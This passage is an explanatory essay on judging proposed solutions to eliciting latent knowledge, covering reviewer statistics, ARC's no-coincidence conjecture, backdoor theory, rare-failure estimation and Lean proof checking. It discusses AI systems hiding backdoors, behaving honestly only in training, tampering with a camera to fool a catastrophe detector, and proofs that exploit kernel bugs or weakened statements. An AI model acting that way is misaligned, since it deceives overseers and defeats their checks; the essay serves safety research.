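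Nobody can use the contest to estimate how often reviewers miss a flaw. That would require proposals that the judges passed as sound and that are known to be flawed, but ARC found a counterexample to every family it described.

### What surviving a review is worth

Failed searches do count for something. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is sound before anyone reviews it, and let *d* be the chance that a reviewer finds a real flaw in a flawed one. Assume for now that reviewers never reject a sound proposal. If *n* independent reviewers all fail to find a flaw, Bayes' rule gives

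*P*(sound) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 5% and *d* is 80%. After one review, the probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%. After three, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008), or about 87%.

This result depends heavily on the reviews being independent. Suppose that 10% of flawed proposals have flaws that no reviewer can see, perhaps because the failure involves something like the fact about transistors. If a single review still catches 80% of all flawed proposals, it must catch about 89% of those with visible flaws. The probability that a proposal is sound after three reviews find no flaw is then only 34%.

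| Reviews survived | All flaws visible | 10% of flawed proposals have invisible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 32% |
| 3 | 87% | 34% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 34.5% |

Suppose there are 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are sound, 95 have flaws that reviewers can't see, and 855 have flaws that they can. Enough reviewing will eventually remove the 855, but adding more reviewers won't separate the 50 sound proposals from the remaining 95 flawed ones.

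The two columns agree after one review, so a reviewer can't tell from the single-review detection rate which column applies. Watching the whole batch wouldn't help much either. If 145 proposals in 1,000 survive every review, the record looks the same whether 50 of them are sound or all 145 are. For a surviving proposal to have more than a 90% chance of being sound, from a 5% start, the invisible share has to be below about 0.6%, and it is hard to see how reviewing alone could establish that.

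Judging by the record of the ELK prize, a 5% prior might be generous. With a prior of 0.5%, a proposal that survives three reviews has only a 39% chance of being sound, even if every flaw is visible, although a very capable AI system could deserve a higher prior than the entrants of 2022. Reviewers also reject sound proposals, for example by accepting a scenario that isn't coherent. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a fifth of sound proposals, three reviewers together reject nearly half, and with the 5% prior, the chance that a surviving proposal is sound drops from 87% to 77%.

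### Language models as breakers

AI systems can also play the breaker and help reviewers search. A breaker has to find candidate scenarios and then recognise which ones are valid counterexamples, and researchers have tested models on tasks resembling both.

Early results on finding counterexamples were poor. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave models 324 programming problems and asked for inputs on which subtly incorrect programs would fail. The best models could solve nearly half of the problems, yet they found counterexamples far less often, even when they could run code. Models have improved much since then, so the numbers are out of date, but the gap is a warning that a system could be good at producing solutions and much worse at finding flaws in them.

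Unlike a program, an argument can't be run to get a definite answer. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of short position texts and had experts rate them. The raters scored, among other things, how central the attacked point was, how strongly the critique attacked it, and whether the critique's claims were correct. Like Carlsmith, Cooper and colleagues expected people to agree more readily about arguments than about conclusions.

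One of their texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only describes what somebody believes. The three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it for spotting a hidden assumption. A reviewer who relied on that model to sort good counterexamples from bad would have rejected a valid argument for a bad reason. A different objection, to the second premise, does defeat the argument: saying that *all* her beliefs are true commits you to her moral beliefs as well.

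Newer models judge arguments better. Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6 out of 100, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026). Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91, because expert ratings are noisy. Judging arguments makes up 60% of the index, and the rest measures logical consistency and reasoning about decision theory. The score for judging arguments is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. By August the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. Cooper and colleagues saw no sign of progress levelling off, and loosely expected models to approach the ceiling for judging arguments in about a year.

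The index doesn't yet score how well models come up with their own objections. It also measures whether a model agrees with experts about objections they could assess, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model handles flaws that experts can't see.

Models can overrate work written by models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before special training, a version of the open model Qwen gave 29% of the model-written ones a score of at least 0.9, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave none of them such a score, and most of its improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques. The 29% may exaggerate the problem, because the dataset's makers had chosen model-written critiques partly for having misled other AI judges. But a proposal that an AI system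 has optimised to persuade could have gone through considerably more selection of this kind.

The test closest to the builder's and breaker's game is *The Counterexample Game* (2026), in which models find counterexamples to a concept's definition, repair it, and repeat. People and models largely agreed in their judgements, though trained people can disagree about what makes a good counterexample. Over many rounds, the definitions got longer but not necessarily better. A solution to ELK could grow in the same way, gaining a clause for each scenario somebody thought of, and its length would then reflect how many attacks had been tried more than whether it would survive the next one.

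Even an unreliable model breaker is worth having, because people can check the counterexamples it finds. Reviewers will spend some time reading bad scenarios, but a single good one is enough to refute a proposal. A better breaker can get reviewers to the 34.5% ceiling sooner by finding flaws they would have found anyway. It can also raise the ceiling to about 72% if it exposes enough of the flaws they can't see to cut the invisible share from 10% to 2%.

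## Stating the problem so that a proof could settle it

Reviewers can't rule out flaws that none of them can see, no matter how many of them attack a proposal. A proof that a method works for every predictor would cover even the scenarios nobody thought of. But mathematicians can only prove a precise statement, and "the reporter answers with what the predictor knows" isn't precise, because nobody has a formal definition of what a model knows. Someone has to write down a mathematical claim worth proving before asking an AI system for a proof.

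Since posing the problem, ARC has been working towards claims that a proof could settle. It now has several exact or nearly exact statements about circuits, backdoors and averages. It takes some work to see how they relate to the original example, which asks whether a diamond is still in its vault.

### From honest answers to explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began by asking why the predictor makes its forecasts, instead of what it knows. In the easy vault scenes, the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond because it expects the diamond to be there. If researchers could explain those forecasts in terms of the predictor's internal computation, they could check whether the same explanation accounts for its forecast for a new plan. If a thief tapes a photograph over the camera lens, the forecast video still shows a diamond, but a different computation produces it, so the researchers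 can reject the plan without knowing what went wrong. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

This version needs no definition of knowledge and no translation of the predictor's concepts into English. But it has no reporter to answer the designers' questions. It only gives them an alarm, which may go off for harmless reasons, such as a guard moving the diamond to another shelf. One ARC researcher listed false alarms among the most worrying objections to the plan.

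We then need to define "explanation", and a formal proof is the obvious candidate. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a project that trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task and constructed several formal proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. But a proof has to rule out every way in which thousands of small errors might add up, which gets very demanding as networks grow.

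ARC turned instead to heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a reason they aren't. Mathematicians have long argued this way about twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). A random set of numbers with the same density as the primes would contain infinitely many such pairs, so you expect the primes to contain infinitely many too. An argument like this can be far shorter than a proof, but it can be wrong, and new information can overturn it.

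ARC also doesn't expect people to read these explanations. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to predict the network's behaviour. A reviewer would therefore have to trust the algorithm, which is why ARC wants precise statements about what such an algorithm can do.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

All this assumes that the explanations exist. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases this assumption on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain why. ARC found that some researchers share this intuition and others don't, and that it is hard to debate when stated so loosely. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025)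 therefore gives an exact version for one simple kind of computation.

A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into another string of the same length, using gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Let *C* be a reversible circuit on 3*n* bits. Let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a verifier *V*, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and takes a circuit *C* and an advice string *π*, such that:

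- for every *C* that has the property *P*, some *π* of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V* accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no *π* makes *V* accept.

("Polynomial" means that the running time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.)

To see why *P* would be an outrageous coincidence, take *n* = 10, so that the circuit acts on 30 bits. If the last ten bits of the input are zeros, the other 20 can be anything, which leaves 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of all the 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has a chance of 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. You would therefore expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of none at all is

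(1 − 2<sup>−10</sup>)<sup>2<sup>20</sup></sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−1024</sup>,

which is roughly 10<sup>−445</sup>.

Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The advice for this circuit can be very short, since *V* only needs to be told that every bit gets flipped. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it because of some structure, and that this structure can be described briefly enough for *V* to check.

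At *n* = 10, the numbers are still too small for this to be convincing. ARC suggests building random circuits from *n*<sup>2</sup> layers of *n* gates, with each gate chosen from 40,320 possibilities. At *n* = 10 that makes 1,000 gates and about 10<sup>4605</sup> ways to choose them, even before counting the wiring. With that many circuits, an enormous number could have the property by luck, even though the odds for each one are 10<sup>−445</sup>. At *n* = 20 the odds are about 10<sup>−455,000</sup> and there are fewer than 10<sup>70,000</sup> circuits, even counting the wiring, so you would no longer expect any circuit to have the property by luck.

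This also answers the common objection that many mathematical facts are true for no particular reason. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, agreed that if ten bits can describe about a thousand possibilities, and each should happen 1% of the time, about ten will happen and nobody needs to explain why. The principle applies only when coincidences turn up much more often than that.

### What the verifier accepts

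One input that breaks the property is enough to show that a circuit lacks it, but showing that a circuit has it is harder because someone has to rule out 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs. Reviewers of a worst-case solution to ELK face the same asymmetry, and the advice string would help with the harder task.

But it wouldn't be a proof. If the conjecture required *V* to reject 100% of the random circuits instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, that would mean that every true claim has a short proof if a short counterexample could have refuted it had it been false. Most complexity theorists doubt this, and so does ARC. The 1% of leeway lets the verifier accept circumstantial evidence.

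In ARC's example, a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* with no discernible pattern. The first *n* bits then no longer matter, so with *n* = 10 there are only 1,024 cases, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit. You would expect one hit, and the chance of none is about 1/*e*, so about 37% of these circuits have the property. *V* has to accept those circuits. Since nothing in their structure distinguishes them from the rest, ARC expects *V* to accept the whole family, including the roughly 63% that lack the property.

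When *V* accepts a circuit, you know that the property would be unsurprising, but not that the circuit has it. You would need more than *V*'s acceptance to know whether a particular network ever helps a thief.

The conjecture could also be true for a dull reason. ARC first tried a version about circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier can check that by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if it gets 1 each time, without advice or any insight into the circuit. Random circuits were also a poor baseline, since many natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute a constant. ARC's next version was about circuits that turn 2*n* bits into *n* bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer worked, but the baseline was still poor, so ARC switched to reversible circuits. Before all of these versions, ARC had proved a similar principle for counting triangles in random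 graphs, but for a reason it considered relatively uninteresting.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that it is "not wedded" to the conjecture's present wording and would want to revise it if someone found another clever sampling-based verifier. It thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. An AI system asked to prove the conjecture might therefore return a correct proof that relies on an unanticipated trick. ARC would then rewrite the statement, and the reviewer would be no closer to a solution to ELK.

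### Can anyone settle it?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hasn't worked on it directly for some time. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted it, although AI systems have recently solved several famous open problems in mathematics. ARC's blog listed no resolution that November.

There are good reasons to expect the conjecture to stay open. If it is true, ARC thinks it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance, however unlikely that is. Researchers might still find a specific verifier that very probably works, but they could never prove that it does. If the conjecture is false, then NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP, so refuting it would also solve the best-known open problem in computer science.

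ARC has worked hard to replace a vague belief with an exact statement, but it expects that people would still have to accept that statement on heuristic grounds, which is awkward for the idea of letting a proof decide. One former ARC intern, who came to find the underlying idea more interesting than he had at first, expects any sufficiently ambitious version to be either false or unprovable.

The main mathematical follow-up concerns the figure of 99%. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, de Bona showed that, given an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. He starts with a slightly weaker form, in which the verifier must turn away 99% of the random circuits that lack the property. The method works like this:

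1. Collect the circuits that the verifier accepts even though they lack *P*.
2. Use a standard result of complexity theory to build a translation that turns each of these into another circuit that lacks *P*, and turns every circuit that has *P* into another circuit that has it.
3. Accept a circuit only if the old verifier accepts both the circuit and its translation.

Circuits with the property always pass both tests. The extra assumption is that, in each round, a suitable translation exposes at least a fixed fraction *δ* of the circuits still wrongly accepted. After *m* rounds, the error is at most 0.01 × (1 − *δ*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If *δ* = 0.1, 88 rounds bring it below one in a million.

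Repeated translation can make the circuit impractically large, though. If each translation squares the size of the circuit, ten rounds raise it to the 1,024th power. Neither Hilton nor De Bona claimed to have settled the question. Hilton found the amplified version of the weak conjecture plausible but didn't see why the extra assumption should be true, and De Bona was inclined to think the original conjecture is false.

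A better percentage would help little with ELK, because it describes random circuits, and trained networks are very different from random ones. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) extends the question to neural networks, where researchers again need to know what behaviour is ordinary before they can call anything a coincidence.

### Backdoors

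The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had more success proving theorems about a different problem, backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger, but behave normally on almost all others. In 2024 ARC released *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, partly because a backdoored model resembles an AI system that behaves well in training and waits for a chance to misbehave.

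The paper studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function *f* from some known class and receives a trigger *x*\* drawn at random from the usual inputs. The attacker then produces a function *f*\* in the same class that gives a different answer at *x*\* but agrees with *f* on all but a tiny fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with its trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

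If the class is easy to learn, the defender can win. Suppose a learning algorithm needs 1,000 examples to get 99% of answers right, and *ε* is one in a million. The defender runs the suspect function on 1,000 random inputs and trains the learner on the results. The chance that *f* and *f*\* differ on any of those inputs is at most 0.1%, so the learner almost certainly learns *f*, even if the suspect function is *f*\*. Since the trigger was random, the learner has about a 99% chance of predicting *f*'s answer on it. The backdoored function gives a different answer on the trigger, so the defender can detect it by comparing the two.

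This argument works only if the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one of the 1% of inputs that the learner gets wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also show that defence can be possible where learning is harder, using decision trees as an example. But no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, as most cryptographers believe it is. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it does on the inputs they try.

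For ELK, the negative theorem may be the more important of the two. If the purpose of a finished network's weights is obscured well enough, a reviewer could be unable to work it out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. Such a method wouldn't help someone who had only the final weights. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, pointed out that a company building on an old base model might have to train a new one from scratch.

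The positive theorem carries over less well, because the game guarantees the defender a clean function to compare against and a random trigger, and nobody has either in the vault. The vault's AI selects its plans for how good the video looks, so a tampering plan that reaches the designers is very far from a random input.

### Estimating rare failures

Since 2025, ARC has organised its work around a question with a numerical answer. Developers build a "catastrophe detector" that examines what a model does and outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. They want to know how often it would output 1 so that they can train the model to reduce that frequency. If catastrophes are rare, measuring the frequency by running the model on random inputs takes far too long.

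Understanding the model's structure could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs.

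ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that something like this is always possible, or at least that structure never leaves you worse off than sampling. Let *M*<sub>*θ*</sub> be a network with parameters *θ*, and let it take two random inputs, a context *c* and a string *x*. For every architecture, there should be an estimator *G* such that every choice of *θ* has an explanation *π*, no longer than a constant multiple of *θ*, with which *G* meets three conditions for every tolerance *ε*:

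- *G* takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/*ε*<sup>2</sup> times.
- Its average squared error over random contexts is at most *ε*<sup>2</sup> times the average variance of the network's output.
- *G* is mechanistic.

For example, if *ε* = 0.01, *G* gets roughly the time of 10,000 runs and must do as well as the average of 10,000 random samples.

The context fixes a flaw in an earlier version, which required a single average. The explanation *π* could have stated that average, and *G* could have copied it. A single number isn't enough to answer a range of randomly chosen questions, so *π* now has to contain something more like an understanding of the network. Another version of the principle requires an explaining algorithm that finds *π* during training, in about the time that training takes. Developers would need this version, because they can't use an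 explanation that nobody can find.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but loosely it means that *G* never extrapolates from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a network on 20-bit inputs outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs checked, and a simple argument from its structure suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate 1, while a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.0001, because there is no known structural reason why the hundred results should bear on the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, this estimate is badly wrong until someone supplies an explanation. The rule exists to guard against networks that behave well only on the inputs people test, which could fool a sampler.

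This problem is more useful to a researcher than the circuit conjecture, because people can test whether an estimator is more accurate than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an estimator that beats sampling on a simple kind of wide network at its random initial settings, and ARC has since turned the problem into a public contest. The paper compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with training still to be covered.

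### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda. ARC supported him in writing down his reasons. He doubts the no-coincidence principle and gives the Hadamard conjecture, a fairly simple statement about matrices, as a possible exception. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but the team could find no simple heuristic argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false, or true for a simple reason everyone had missed.

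He worried more about what he calls empirical regularities. If you type "Barack" into the language model GPT-2, it continues with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to treat this as a brute fact about the training data. But if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves nicely whenever we test it" might count as one too, and the explanation would leave unexplained the behavior people wanted to understand.

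Matolcsi argued that explaining everything wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program that rewards deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that is planning a deception. Matolcsi called this the problem of capacity allocation and saw no plan for solving it.

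ARC replied in 2026 that both problems now look much smaller. In a purely computational setting, it intends to explain everything. For instance, if a chess program becomes 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC wants to derive that figure from the program's workings, more accurately than by playing out the games. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about a trillion parameters, built up during training. The estimator would use computing time to handle unimportant details instead, so there would be no budget to divide up.

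ARC would prefer the simplest brute facts that account for the data. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts would search for a simpler explanation of that behavior.

This improves on the position Matolcsi criticised, mainly because it is easier to prove wrong. It also makes the plan more ambitious, as ARC acknowledges, and leaves the hard part for later. Another ARC researcher had earlier conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic alignment application can avoid empirical regularities. ARC now argues that people can safely learn about the outside world from samples because the world, unlike a model's parameters, has not been optimised to look good to them. But ARC has spent very little time on the details.

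One of Matolcsi's objections is that an explanation of the predicted video might rely on the AI's goals. People often explain events this way. For example, there will be food in the shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and it is their job to stack the shelves. Similarly, the vault's camera will show a diamond because that is the AI's goal and the AI is very competent. This explanation works equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera. Matolcsi didn't know how anyone would decide how much to allow explanations of this kind.

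ARC's published reply deals mostly with a related case, in which the AI builds another AI to do the job. ARC agrees that its methods guarantee nothing about the second AI. In the vault case, a full explanation of the AI's computation would have to show how the AI intended to keep the diamond on camera. The problem may therefore disappear if the larger plan works, but nobody has yet produced such an explanation.

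The people involved disagree about the odds of success. Matolcsi recalled that colleagues gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of succeeding, while he gave them about zero. Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run ARC, gives about a 10% chance of success before AI systems make the team's work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding them is tractable for neural networks.

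### What the proofs would leave open

Even if an AI system proved everything in this programme that anyone can currently state, and mathematicians confirmed the proofs, much of the programme would still depend on argument rather than proof.

| Statement | Where it stands | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No-coincidence conjecture | Open, and perhaps unprovable if true | Whether the advice describes real structure, and whether the result tells us anything about trained networks |
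| Backdoor theorems | Proved, with obfuscation as an assumption of the negative result | Whether tampering resembles a backdoor with a random trigger |
| Matching sampling principle, with explanations that an algorithm can find | Open, with one term undefined | Whether the chosen definition of "mechanistic" is the right one, and what to do about real-world inputs |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | No precise statement exists | Whether a forecast with the usual explanation means that the diamond is there |

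The matching sampling principle would be the most valuable of these to prove. It would replace a disputed belief about whether explanations exist with a theorem, and the version with an explaining algorithm would also cover whether developers have the resources to find them. But even a perfect estimate of how often a detector outputs 1 doesn't help if the detector misses the tampering. If the detector relies on video of the vault, and the AI tampers with the camera so that the video looks perfect, the detector outputs 0 every time, and the correct estimate is zero even though the diamond is gone.

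The Alignment Research Center lists a model that evades its detector as a separate issue, which it mostly leaves aside while it works on estimation. But that issue is more or less the original problem, because a detector that could detect invisible tampering would already do what ELK was meant to do for the vault.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the main candidate for using explanations to solve ELK, but it is the part for which ARC has no conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that if you understand why a model's predictions are accurate in training, you can predict when they will stop being accurate, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He is confident that such explanations would transform alignment, but he doesn't think others should find it obvious that they solve the central problem.

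If an AI system presented a proof of the matching sampling principle as a solution to ELK, a reviewer would therefore need to ask it for the missing step, which is to define exactly what it means for two forecasts to have the same explanation and to say why a forecast with the usual explanation can't come from a rigged camera. If the system could do that, mathematicians might be able to prove the rest. Somebody would still have to decide whether the definition matches what the vault's owners wanted to know.

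## What a proof checker leaves for people to judge

Suppose an AI system supplies the missing definition and a proof that some training method always yields an honest reporter. The proof might run to millions of lines, too many for anyone to read, but a computer could check every step if the system wrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Reviewers would still have to work out exactly what the system had proved, and for ELK that could be most of the work.

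### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as other programming languages treat 7 as an object of the type "whole number". Suppose *p* is a proof of *P*, and *h* is a proof that *P* implies *Q*. In Lean, *h* is a function that turns proofs of *P* into proofs of *Q*, so *h*(*p*) is a proof of *Q*. To check this, a program only has to confirm that *h* takes a proof of *P* and that *p* is one. The program checks every step of a long proof in the same mechanical way.

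This program is Lean's kernel. People and AI systems usually write brief instructions such as "use induction", which the rest of Lean expands into a full proof in the kernel's own notation for the kernel to check. The rest of Lean can therefore contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), defends this design by arguing that an attacker could bypass those other parts anyway, so the kernel has to catch bad proofs by itself.

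When a kernel checks a proof, the proof's length hardly matters to a reviewer. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, suggests that the verifier should check the answer and a human should check the question. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is hundreds of pages long, but the theorem's statement is very short.

The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function, *ζ*, equals zero. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean. The statement takes up one line of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In ordinary notation, that line says that for every complex number *s*,

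if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Any number theorist can confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer can check the proof quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the fully expanded proof occupies about 62 gigabytes and that one checker finished checking it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine.

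The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They used four criteria from a blog post published nine days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement, and not another one with the same name.
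4. The kernel accepts the proof.

For the third criterion, somebody wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. Computers can settle the last three criteria, but people have to judge the first.

### The kernel and its bugs

A kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof only because of a bug. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Once somebody had reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction, Lean's developers had a fix within an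 hour. According to de Moura, Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report about nanoda.

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura described several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, which a colleague at OpenAI had found using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. So a second checker is worth running, but an author who looks for a proof that fools both checkers could fool them much more often than an accidental error would.

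Lean has since gained several more kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the kernel and its proof under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. This is slightly circular because the official Lean kernel checked the proof. A compiler bug could also make con-leche go wrong, and con-ron, a second version in another programming language, guards against that.

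*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports no case so far of an AI agent trying to exploit such bugs without explicit instructions. A reviewer who distrusts whoever wrote an ELK proof may not want to rely on that record, but can run half a dozen checkers on the proof. A flaw in all of the checkers is probably much less likely than a flaw in the theorem's statement.

### What the theorem assumes

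Lean also lets an author add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. An author who added "every reporter is honest" as an axiom could prove the ELK theorem in one step. Reviewers can guard against this by having Lean list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept. One is the axiom of choice, and the other two are about when Lean may treat statements or objects as equal.

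An assumption can also be part of the theorem's statement. For example, an AI system might prove that the time penalty yields an honest reporter *if* training finds the reporter with the lowest loss. The proof checker's list of axioms would contain only the standard ones, because the theorem is true whether or not training does this. Reviewers would have to read the statement to find the assumption, then decide whether to believe it.

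Experts can be wrong about an assumption for decades. Computer scientists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that many problems are hard. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions on *n* true-or-false variables can all hold at once, needs at least 2<sup>*δn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed *δ* > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, recounts that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that Lean checked, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

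If the Exponential Time Hypothesis were disproved, Lean would still accept the proof of a theorem that assumes it, but the theorem would no longer give anyone a reason to think that the problem it describes is hard. Similarly, a theorem about honest reporters could assume something about how neural networks learn that turns out to be false, perhaps after developers had already built a system that relied on the theorem.

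### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many AI-written proofs don't come with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers OpenAI's 6 October 2026 release of manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two.

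Xena reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, and that the three withdrawn papers had none. A proof checker is very good at catching this kind of mistake, since a step with the wrong sign normally won't compile. But three withdrawals are too few to compare error rates, and Lean code doesn't mean that anyone has checked the paper's main result.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had provided some code with each paper without claiming that it covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

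### A true theorem that says too little

The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement means and what its users wanted to know. Some gaps do little harm. For example, Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem according to which *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Nobody will be able to prove the statement, and sooner or later somebody will find the mistake.

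A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof then goes through. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a deliberate example from Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproved in its usual form. For even numbers from 6 upwards, one can state the conjecture as follows:

for every even *n* ≥ 6, there are primes *p* and *q* such that *p* + *q* = *n*.

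Now change the ending slightly:

for every even *n* ≥ 6, there are primes *p* and *q* such that (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

The two versions are equivalent in school arithmetic, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the second version for every *n* of 6 or more. That version requires only that two primes add up to *n* or less, which is trivial.

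A statement that used this trick passed all six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran. These results were correct, because the proof is valid for the altered statement. Testing the number 20 is enough to expose the problem, since 3 + 3 is not 20. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, the pair gave the right sum for only one.

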